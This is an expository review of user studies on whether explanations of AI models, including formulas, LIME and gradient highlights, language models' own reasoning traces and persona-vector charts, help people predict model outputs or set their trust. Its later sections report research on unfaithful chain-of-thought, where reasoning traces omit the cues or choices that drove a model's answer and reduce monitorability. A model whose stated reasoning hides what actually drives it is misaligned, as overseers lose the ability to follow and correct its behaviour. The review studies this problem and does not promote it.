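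None of the four displays changed trust significantly. With about 40 people in each group, Cheng and colleagues could easily have missed a rise of half a point, but the display that produced the best understanding had almost no effect on trust. The participants' comments suggest why. One called the algorithm reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others thought that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, or wanted to plead their case to an admissions officer. A bar chart addresses none of these objections. Some also distrusted the algorithm because of the unnamed variables, but every group had those, including the control.

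Participants also never learned whether the algorithm chose good students. It was trained on a hundred invented applicants whom two of the researchers had graded using their own judgement. Even someone who understood such an algorithm perfectly would have little reason to trust it more.

### Showing people how the predictions turned out

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared explanations with outcome feedback (telling people after each prediction what really happened). In two experiments, 800 and 711 participants estimated the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would both want a second date. They then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own.

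Some people got no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of the variables that mattered most to the system overall, or a chart of the variables that mattered most to its prediction for that couple. These charts summarise a model, so they reveal less than a complete formula. Half the people in each of these groups also learned the outcome after each couple.

Ahn and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which they call behavioural trust, though it measures reliance. Feedback increased it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. Feedback is therefore the more dependable way to increase reliance, but it is less certain that its effect is larger, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

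Accuracy improved less than reliance did. The system's predictions alone reduced people's errors by 14.6%. The reduction was 15.8% or 17.0% with a chart, 18.5% with feedback, and about 22% with both. But the added improvement with charts could be due to chance in both experiments, and feedback had a statistically significant effect on accuracy only in the larger one.

Feedback can also mislead people. When they learned that moving towards the system's prediction had made their answer worse, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple, and their errors tended to increase. The system was more accurate than they were on average, so relying on it less after one bad result was usually a mistake.

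Feedback lets a person compare the model's output with real outcomes, which seeing the model's workings does not. The price formula shows how much the model adds for a bathroom, but not whether buyers pay that much. From sale prices, a person can learn how far off the model tends to be and how far off she is herself. She needs to know both before deciding whose estimate to prefer.

In the original flats experiment, everyone got this kind of feedback during the ten practice rounds. They had already seen how well the model did, which may be why showing them its formula didn't make them follow it more. But the experiment that asked people for their own estimates before showing them the model's gave no feedback on the model, and its planned comparison still found no significant difference in reliance. The average weight of advice was 0.64 with either visible model and 0.55 with the hidden two-variable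 one, so a small effect on reliance remains possible.

A track record covers only the cases that have already come up. Apart from two studios, none of the ten practice flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the practice rounds didn't prepare people for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula never corrected the estimate for that flat better than people who couldn't, even though knowing the formula should have been most useful there. They did worse unless they saw a warning or had first estimated the price themselves. For some predictions, such as a patient's risk of developing a disease decades from now, useful feedback may arrive too late or not at all.

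### Where the chain holds

When people can calculate a model by hand, the chain from display to action holds as far as prediction. The formula describes the model accurately, and people can read a short one well enough to predict the model's output. With eight variables, the chain breaks before prediction, although the admissions experiment suggests that a chart or an interactive tool can help somewhat.

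The links to trust and action are much weaker. Knowing how the model works raised confidence slightly in one experiment but not in its repeat, and it left trust in the admissions algorithm about the same. It often made people accept bad estimates and did not clearly make them follow good ones more closely. Whether people check an output at all may also depend on how much detail they see and whether the output violates their expectations.

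All the flats experiments used linear regression models and tested members of the public in a single short session. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left experts and deep neural networks to later work. Nobody could repeat their design exactly with a language model of 2025 or 2026, because such a model has too many weights to calculate its output by hand. A "visible" version would have to summarise the model's workings, and the summary might not be faithful. In the 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues, a dashboard also made people more likely to accept wrong advice. But participants did not have to predict the classifier's output, so the experiment cannot show whether people who are better at predicting a model are still worse at correcting its mistakes.

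## Using highlights and examples to predict a complex model

People who cannot work out a model's output by hand may still be able to predict it from highlights on the input or from similar examples. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that these explanations generally make people feel they understand a model better. When researchers tested that understanding, for instance by asking people to predict the model's output (forward simulation), the results were mixed.

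### How a highlight is computed

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It requires no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. Suppose a classifier gives a hotel review a 90% chance of being fake. The procedure is:

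1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a review these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words, or greying out patches, at random.
3. Record the model's output for each copy.
4. Fit a simple formula that estimates these outputs from which words are present, using only a handful of words.
5. Colour those words in the original review according to their weight in the formula.

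Step 4 looks for the formula with the smallest total error, and copies that resemble the original count for more:

total error = sum over all copies of closeness × (model's output − formula's output)²

closeness = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²)

Distance measures how much a copy differs from the original, and σ sets how quickly copies stop counting as they become less similar.

Suppose removing the word "Chicago" from a review lowers the model's output from 90% to 60%, removing "luxury" lowers it to 80%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. A formula that starts at 50%, adds 30 points for "Chicago" and adds 10 for "luxury" reproduces all four outputs. The person then sees the review with "Chicago" in a strong colour and "luxury" in a paler one.

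Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words it should find. It found more than 90% of them. Researchers have no such list of correct words for a complex model, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting process makes the highlights uncertain.

Many methods for images use gradients instead. They calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colour the pixels with the largest effect.

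### What a correct highlight leaves out

LIME's formula describes how the model behaves close to one input. A word that matters a lot in one review may matter little in another. LIME also fits the formula to copies of that input with words deleted, whereas a new review contains different words.

In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a classifier judged this sentence from a film review to be positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." When they changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", the classifier judged it negative. LIME had picked out all three words that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. Nobody could have guessed from those weights that replacing the words would reverse the verdict. After seeing LIME or one of the other displays in the study, people predicted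 the new verdict correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

Highlights cannot show some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so highlighting any one patch would not explain the label.

### Two ways to measure a false gain

A highlight can reveal the answer in a forward simulation, as can a reasoning trace that ends with the verdict. If green marks words that push a classifier towards "positive" and red marks words that push it towards "negative", people can predict the verdict by seeing which colour dominates. They might correctly predict 60 of 100 verdicts without the highlights and 95 with them, an apparent gain of 35 points. But on new reviews without highlights, they may go straight back to 60%.

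Researchers can prevent this by showing the display only while people learn about the model, then testing them on new inputs without it. In a counterfactual simulation, the display can stay on screen because it explains only the original input.

A false gain can also appear if the display helps people do the model's task themselves. Suppose someone knows nothing about the classifier and always predicts that it will give the verdict she thinks is right. Highlights on words like "awful" help her read the reviews, so she judges 80% of them correctly instead of 70%. If her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, her scores will be:

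| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews she judges correctly | 70% | 80% |
| Verdicts she predicts, if the classifier is right 90% of the time | 66% | 74% |
| Verdicts she predicts, if the classifier is right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

In the first test, she appears to have become 8 points better at predicting the classifier, although she has learned nothing about it. Choosing test cases so that the classifier is right on half of them removes this false gain.

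Recent studies do not always include these controls. In the forward simulation in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people could see the explanation while predicting each output. The researchers also chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time. Higher scores could therefore come from leakage, from better reading of the texts, or from real understanding of the model.

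### Small gains from most displays

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well 280 online workers could predict the behavior of a neural network that answered questions about photographs. Each worker got one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000. For the exact-answer test, the researchers paired the questions with random photographs. Most photographs paired with the umbrella question probably had no umbrella in them, so trying to work out the true answer was of little use.

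Workers who were shown the network's answer after each practice photograph predicted 51% of its exact answers in the test, compared with 21% for workers who got no feedback. Feedback also raised accuracy from 63% to 76% when workers predicted whether the network would be right or wrong. Workers discovered, for example, that the network usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

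The displays made no statistically significant difference, whether or not people received feedback. One was a bar chart of the network's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden. Another showed which parts of the photograph and question the network's attention mechanism had weighted most. A third was a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that marks broad regions. In some groups the display stayed on the screen during the test, where any leakage would have raised the scores, but there was still no clear gain.

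The heat maps contained some information about the network's failures. A small neural network correctly predicted 73% of successes and failures from the question and the heat map, and 65% from the question and the photograph. But the small network had been trained on far more examples than any worker saw. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the displays.

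Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of display, with both controls in place. They tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the displays were:

- Anchor, a rule such as "if the word 'bittersweet' is present, the verdict will almost certainly be positive".
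- Prototype, which shows the most similar example that the network has learned, along with the important words or variables.
- Decision boundary, a series of small edits that ends when the network's output changes.
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

In the forward simulation, students studied 16 examples of the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with the display added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

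| Display | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the display | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data. LIME's gain on incomes therefore includes counterfactual tests, and no display produced a significant gain in forward simulation alone. Only two of the 20 results were significant, and chance would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. But most estimates had a margin of error of around 9 points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

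Students in the forward simulation could not look back at the examples, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Similar examples may have helped more in the counterfactual simulation because students could compare them directly with the current input. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the students answered correctly.

### Finding a hidden shortcut

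Highlights have helped people most with a model that relied on a simple shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. It learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background, at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, two of them wrong. At first, 12 students suggested the classifier might be using snow, and 10 trusted it to work well in the real world. After the students saw highlights on the same photographs, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

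The students did not have to predict any outputs, and nobody saw the photographs again without highlights, so a second look may account for some of the change. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a similar wolf classifier by forward simulation. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of about 240 on each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without highlights. They could look back at the five images they had just studied.

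Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each display. Hase and Bansal had the same people make the same predictions before and after seeing a display, which Colin and colleagues argued mixes the effect of the display with that of practice. One group saw a map of the visually striking parts of each image, which did not depend on the model. If highlights help only by making people pay more attention, this map should help too.

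The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused. The table shows gains over the group with no highlights, calculated from the published scores and averaged over the three rounds. Asterisks again mark statistically significant gains.

| Display | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
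|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without highlights | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3* | −1.3 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Map unrelated to the model | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

The gain for Grad-CAM on the wolf classifier is the largest in any of these studies. It was about as large in the last round as in the first, which suggests that 15 examples without highlights were too few for most people to discover the rule about snow.

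The gains on leaves are harder to interpret. Saliency maps, the simplest gradient method, added 13 points in the first round but only 4 in the third, because people without highlights were also learning from the examples. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge on this task, since they did not expect online workers to know any botany. But the highlights may have taught people to tell the two plant families apart, which would help them predict an accurate classifier even if they learned little about how it works.

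The best method depended on the task. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad patches mark a snowy background well, while saliency maps are better for showing the veins and edges of a leaf. Standard measures of how faithfully highlights reflect the model did not predict which ones would help people.

### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues think highlights failed on the foxes because they show where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A highlighted patch of snow needs no further explanation. But if a fox's ear is highlighted, the model could be responding to how pointed the ear is or how wide it is at the base, and these would lead to different predictions for the next fox. Highlights tended to be less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation across three tasks, which also differed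 in other ways.

Text can have the same problem. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied a simple classifier of Chicago hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as a strong sign of a fake. Highlighting that word would be correct, but would not help anyone predict the result for a review of a Houston hotel. People who write fake reviews may tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city. A classifier that Qu and colleagues trained on broader patterns of this kind did better on reviews from other cities than one trained on individual words.

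The difference between "where" and "what" may also explain why LIME seemed to help more with incomes than with film reviews. Every personal record has the same variables, so someone who learns how education affected one prediction can try applying that to the next. But a word that mattered in one film review may not appear in the next.

When a model relies on a shortcut, a display of its workings helps people predict it only if the display can reveal the shortcut. The network that answered questions about photographs used many shortcuts, such as answering "no" to questions about rain. A heat map over a photograph is a poor way to show that the photograph hardly affects the answer, but feedback on the network's answers made this obvious.

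A display can also add little once people have learned to predict the model from examples. But more room for improvement was not enough to produce a gain. Without highlights, people correctly predicted the fox classifier's output 60% of the time and the film-review classifier's 63% of the time. Displays helped less with these than with leaves or incomes, where people started above 70%.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use a highlight when they have no knowledge of the subject. In the experiment, 200 people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked that stretch. People practised on 20 lines with feedback, then were tested on 20 more without it. The heat map stayed on screen during the test, but its position was unrelated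 to the class, so it could not reveal the answer.

When the heat map covered exactly the right stretch, people predicted 69% of the classes correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 predicted at least 80% correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. When the researchers shifted the heat map so that only 70% of it overlapped with the right stretch, average accuracy fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%. With 55% overlap, accuracy was about the same, yet 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

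Every group in this experiment saw a heat map, so the experiment does not measure a simulation gain. But the rule was simpler than anything a real neural network is likely to use, and more than half of the people with a perfect heat map still scored below 80%. The heat map showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the rule depended on the direction of the bump.

The studies by Chandrasekaran, Hase, Colin and their colleagues all used classifiers that are much simpler than current language models. In 2026, Hong and Roth compared highlights turned into words with language models' written reasons for their own answers. The written reasons were substantially more useful for predicting how the models would respond to altered inputs, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). Many recent tests replace the human participants with another language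 model to save money and time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation, so a high score may not mean that the explanation would help a person.

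## Using a language model's own explanations to predict it

When a highlight marks a fox's ear as important, people still have to work out what about the ear mattered. A language model can write out its reasons, either in a reasoning trace before its answer or in an explanation afterwards. Researchers have used counterfactual simulation to test whether reading these helps people predict the model's other answers.

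### One question from start to finish

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to explanations that a model writes in its own words. One of their examples shows how it works, with the addition of step 4, which comes from later studies:

1. The researcher asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes.
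2. GPT-4 explains that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
3. The researcher prepares an altered question: is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?
4. A person who has seen the original question and answer, but not the explanation, predicts GPT-4's answer to the altered question.
5. She reads the explanation and predicts again. Pork belly is pork, so she expects another yes.
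6. The researcher puts the altered question to GPT-4, which answers no.

Her second prediction is wrong, although she reasoned well from a coherent and factually correct explanation. Comparing steps 4 and 5 over many questions gives the simulation gain.

Chen and colleagues left out step 4. Instead, they measured precision, which is how often the model gave the answer people inferred from its explanation, counting only the altered questions where people could infer one. Their main dataset was StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision for GPT-4 was 81% with reasoning traces and 84% with after-the-fact explanations. For the older GPT-3.5, it was about 77% with either. Random guessing would get 50%, but we don't know how many of these answers people could have predicted without an explanation. People could infer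 an answer to only about 59% of the altered questions, even though language models had written those questions to follow from the explanations.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. They then compared four explanations of the same question and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot explain a correlation that close to zero. Picking the most convincing of several explanations is therefore unlikely to help someone predict the model any better. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more useful for prediction.

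### Seven ways to alter a question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included step 4 and tested whether the result depends on how the researcher alters the question. They took questions from StrategyQA and had three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) write altered versions. They also made four more controlled kinds of change:

- Changed assumption: "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about whether a president would visit Berlin if France had one instead of a king.
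- Added fact: "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- Replaced term: a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car becomes one about a sports car.
- Changed quantity: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanation was either a reasoning trace or one given after the answer. Participants were told to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong. The table shows how often their predictions were correct, based on 100 questions of each type. The second column shows how often the model's answer stayed the same after the alteration, calculated from Hong and Roth's full set of questions.

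| Altered question | Model's answer stayed the same | Correct predictions without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48% | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed assumption | 47% | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added fact | 65% | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced term | 60% | 76% | 80% | +4 |
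| Changed quantity | 60% | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall, as published | | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models acting as judges. The human results are not consistent, since accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another. The overall gain is also too small to distinguish from chance. If we treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent, the standard error of the gain is:

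√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

That gives a 95% range from about −3 to +7 percentage points. The true error could be smaller, because people answered the same questions in both phases. If one prediction in ten changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the range would still just include zero. But several altered questions came from each original, so the 700 predictions carry less information than 700 unrelated ones would. Some of the gain could also have come from seeing the questions a second time, because nobody answered twice without getting an explanation. For a single row of the table, the same calculation gives a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so even the 6-point gain could be due to chance.

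The type of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across question types. People did best on the types where the model tended to repeat its first answer, and some wrote that they had simply expected it to.

They did worse than a coin flip when the question changed an assumption. For instance, GPT-4 had answered that you cannot replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The new question asked whether you could if the Oscars had the same size, shape and weight as standard pins. In its reasoning trace, GPT-4 had mentioned the different shapes and weights, which suggests that it would now answer yes. But it had also mentioned that Oscars are meant to honour acting, which suggests that it would still answer no. The trace doesn't show which reason mattered more.

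### More confidence without more accuracy

Participants also rated how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 out of 5 without explanations to 4.38 with them. On Hong and Roth's scale, 4 means "confident" and 5 means "very confident", so the average rating with explanations was above "confident", even though more than a third of participants' predictions were wrong.

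A justified rise in confidence would have come with a large rise in accuracy. The averages cannot show whether people became more confident mainly about the predictions they got right, but some explanations clearly made people confident in wrong predictions. One participant changed a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. They inferred that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer.

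People who read an explanation may therefore feel they can predict a model when they can't. Hong and Roth did not test whether explanations make people accept the model's answers more readily, which is a separate effect.

### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and their predictions improved much more than people's did. The table shows average gains in percentage points across all the models and alterations.

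| Judge | Gain with reasoning traces | Gain with after-the-fact explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (weaker) | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (stronger) | 14.9 | 15.6 |

Much of the contrast with people comes from the scoring. People had to answer yes or no, but a judge could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it guess more often. On the altered questions that GPT-4 wrote, for example, GPT-4.1 guessed 77% of the time without GPT-4's reasoning traces and 92% of the time with them. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% on all the questions, but only from 86% to 88% on the questions where it guessed. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to guess, the overall gain would have been about 7 points instead of about 15.

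The same pattern holds for GPT-4's other explanations. Across all seven alterations, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by an average of 2 to 3 points, close to the gain for people. This comparison is rough because GPT-4.1 attempted more questions when it had explanations, and the extra ones were probably harder.

The simulation gain from an explanation also depends on how accurate the judge is without it. When the altered question added a fact, GPT-4's reasoning traces raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 60.3% to 81.8%, and the stronger judge's from 82.2% to 83.2%. Both judges saw the same questions and explanations, but the explanations mostly supplied what the stronger judge could already work out. The gain can therefore shrink as the judge improves.

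The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions both answered, a judge's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

Reasoning traces helped the judges no more than after-the-fact explanations did, but Hong and Roth found that traces helped much more on a different task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), three small language models answered questions about a passage of text, and a judge predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Reasoning traces increased the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4.5 points for after-the-fact explanations. In one trace, the model wrote that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so the judge could predict that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

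### Results for newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found clearer gains with 18 models newer than GPT-4 (2023), including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the tasks, a model read a short description of a person and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted its answer for another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two facts. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model they were predicting.

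Mayne and colleagues adjust for starting accuracy by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% gives 0.40, while a rise from 50% to 58% gives only 0.16. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Average scores also varied by subject, from 0.06 on moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes.

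These tasks suit written explanations unusually well because each description lists a few facts, any of which the model can name as its reason, and there are only two possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of odder behaviour, such as mistakes and unexpected choices in response to users' open-ended requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models explained their own responses, and other language models predicted whether a specific edit to the request would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

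Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the results of thousands of experiments on it. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. Neither study used human predictors, so Hong and Roth's small experiment with GPT-4 remains the most direct evidence here on human readers.

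### Why an unfaithful explanation can still help

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a model's later answers fit its explanation, but not whether the explanation describes what produced the first answer. A model might state a rule that played no part in its first answer and still answer the next question as the rule implies.

An explanation, like a highlight, may also simply help the reader understand the subject. In the experiment with text passages, Llama 3's reasoning traces raised the judge's score by 24.0 points for predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other models. Llama 3's traces do not describe how those other models work, so much of their value probably came from what they revealed about the passage.

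Mayne and colleagues did a similar check by swapping each explanation for one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. For the best GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. Models' own explanations had a small advantage in all five families, so they do seem to contain some information about the model that an outside model cannot supply, but most of the gain does not depend on that information.

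An unfaithful explanation misleads when a change to the prompt affects the stated reason or the real cause, but not both. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, in all 30 attempts, and the reason given in its reasoning trace was that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

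Someone who believed that trace would probably predict the model well if the researchers rearranged only the other 13 shows, but she would be wrong most of the time if they moved *Phineas and Ferb*. The trace could therefore score nearly perfectly or terribly on a test, depending on which shows the researchers moved.

Explanations of moral choices can fail in the same way. In one of Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

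### How faithful is written reasoning?

Researchers cannot read a model's true reasons directly, so they usually test faithfulness by interfering with the model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) edited models' reasoning traces, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed. An unchanged answer suggests that the model depended little on the trace. Models relied heavily on their traces in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. On most tasks, the reasoning of larger and more capable models was less faithful.

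Later models trained specifically to reason seem to do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in exam questions and checked whether models mentioned the cues that had influenced them. Three reasoning models did so much more reliably than conventional ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports an improvement, but not complete faithfulness. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) also used hidden cues and found that reasoning models don't always mention the ones that influenced them. Mayne and colleagues warn that such tests are becoming less informative, because the cues rarely influence the newest models.

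A reasoning trace can also leave out something important without containing anything false. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can follow a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues found such an omission when a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, its trace contained nothing about how it would portray him, so a careful reader would have had no warning of this. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, so encouraging results from the reasoning models of 2025 may not apply to their successors.

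## Internal features of language models shown to chatbot users

A reasoning trace can leave out what determines the model's answer, so some researchers show people patterns in the model's activations instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a live dashboard of these patterns could help chatbot users spot errors and trust the chatbot to the right degree. The dashboard could also warn users when a pattern linked to unsafe behaviour becomes active.

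Research groups at MIT and Harvard have each built a display that shows a chatbot's internal features to people with no technical training. Users liked both displays, and both affected trust. But neither group has directly tested whether its display helps people predict what a chatbot will say.

### From written instructions to a chart

The trait chart that Karny and colleagues built at MIT covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. Each pair has a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. For sycophancy, the researchers found the vector like this:

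1. Another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions. One half of each pair told the chatbot to flatter and the other told it to be honest. Haiku also wrote 40 questions that should bring out the difference.
2. Llama answered every question under every set of instructions, which gave 400 answers, and the researchers saved its activations.
3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how sycophantic each answer was from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the flattering instructions only if they scored above 50, and answers to the honest instructions only if they scored below 50.
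4. They averaged the activations over each answer, then over all the answers they had kept on each side.
5. They subtracted the honest average from the flattering average.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the flattering average is (5, 6) and the honest average is (2, 2), subtracting the honest average from the flattering one gives the persona vector b, (3, 4).

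When someone writes instructions for her own chatbot, the interface runs them through Llama and takes the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Call these a. The chatbot's score for the trait is the distance that a extends in the direction of b:

s = (a · b) ÷ |b|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |b| is the length of b. If a is (2, 1), then:

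s = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 10 ÷ 5 = 2

Raw scores run much higher for some traits than for others, so the researchers divided each score by the highest one that Haiku's most extreme instructions for that trait produced. If the highest sycophancy score was 5, a score of 2 becomes 0.4, and the chart shows a wedge marked 40% sycophantic. A negative score lengthens the "honest" wedge instead, so the chart never shows a chatbot as both sycophantic and honest.

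The score also depends on the length and format of the instructions, which have little to do with character. Short instructions produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were unstable unless the instructions were in complete, punctuated sentences. A designer might therefore lower her chatbot's sycophancy score just by adding two harmless sentences.

### What the scores can predict

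To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 more sets of instructions for each trait, five meant to express it at each of five levels. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounts for. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

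These figures compare the scores with the trait level requested in the prompts, not with what the chatbot later said in conversation. People can usually recognize instructions written to be sycophantic by reading them. It is harder to predict the effect of an innocent instruction such as "be supportive", and the check provides no evidence about that.

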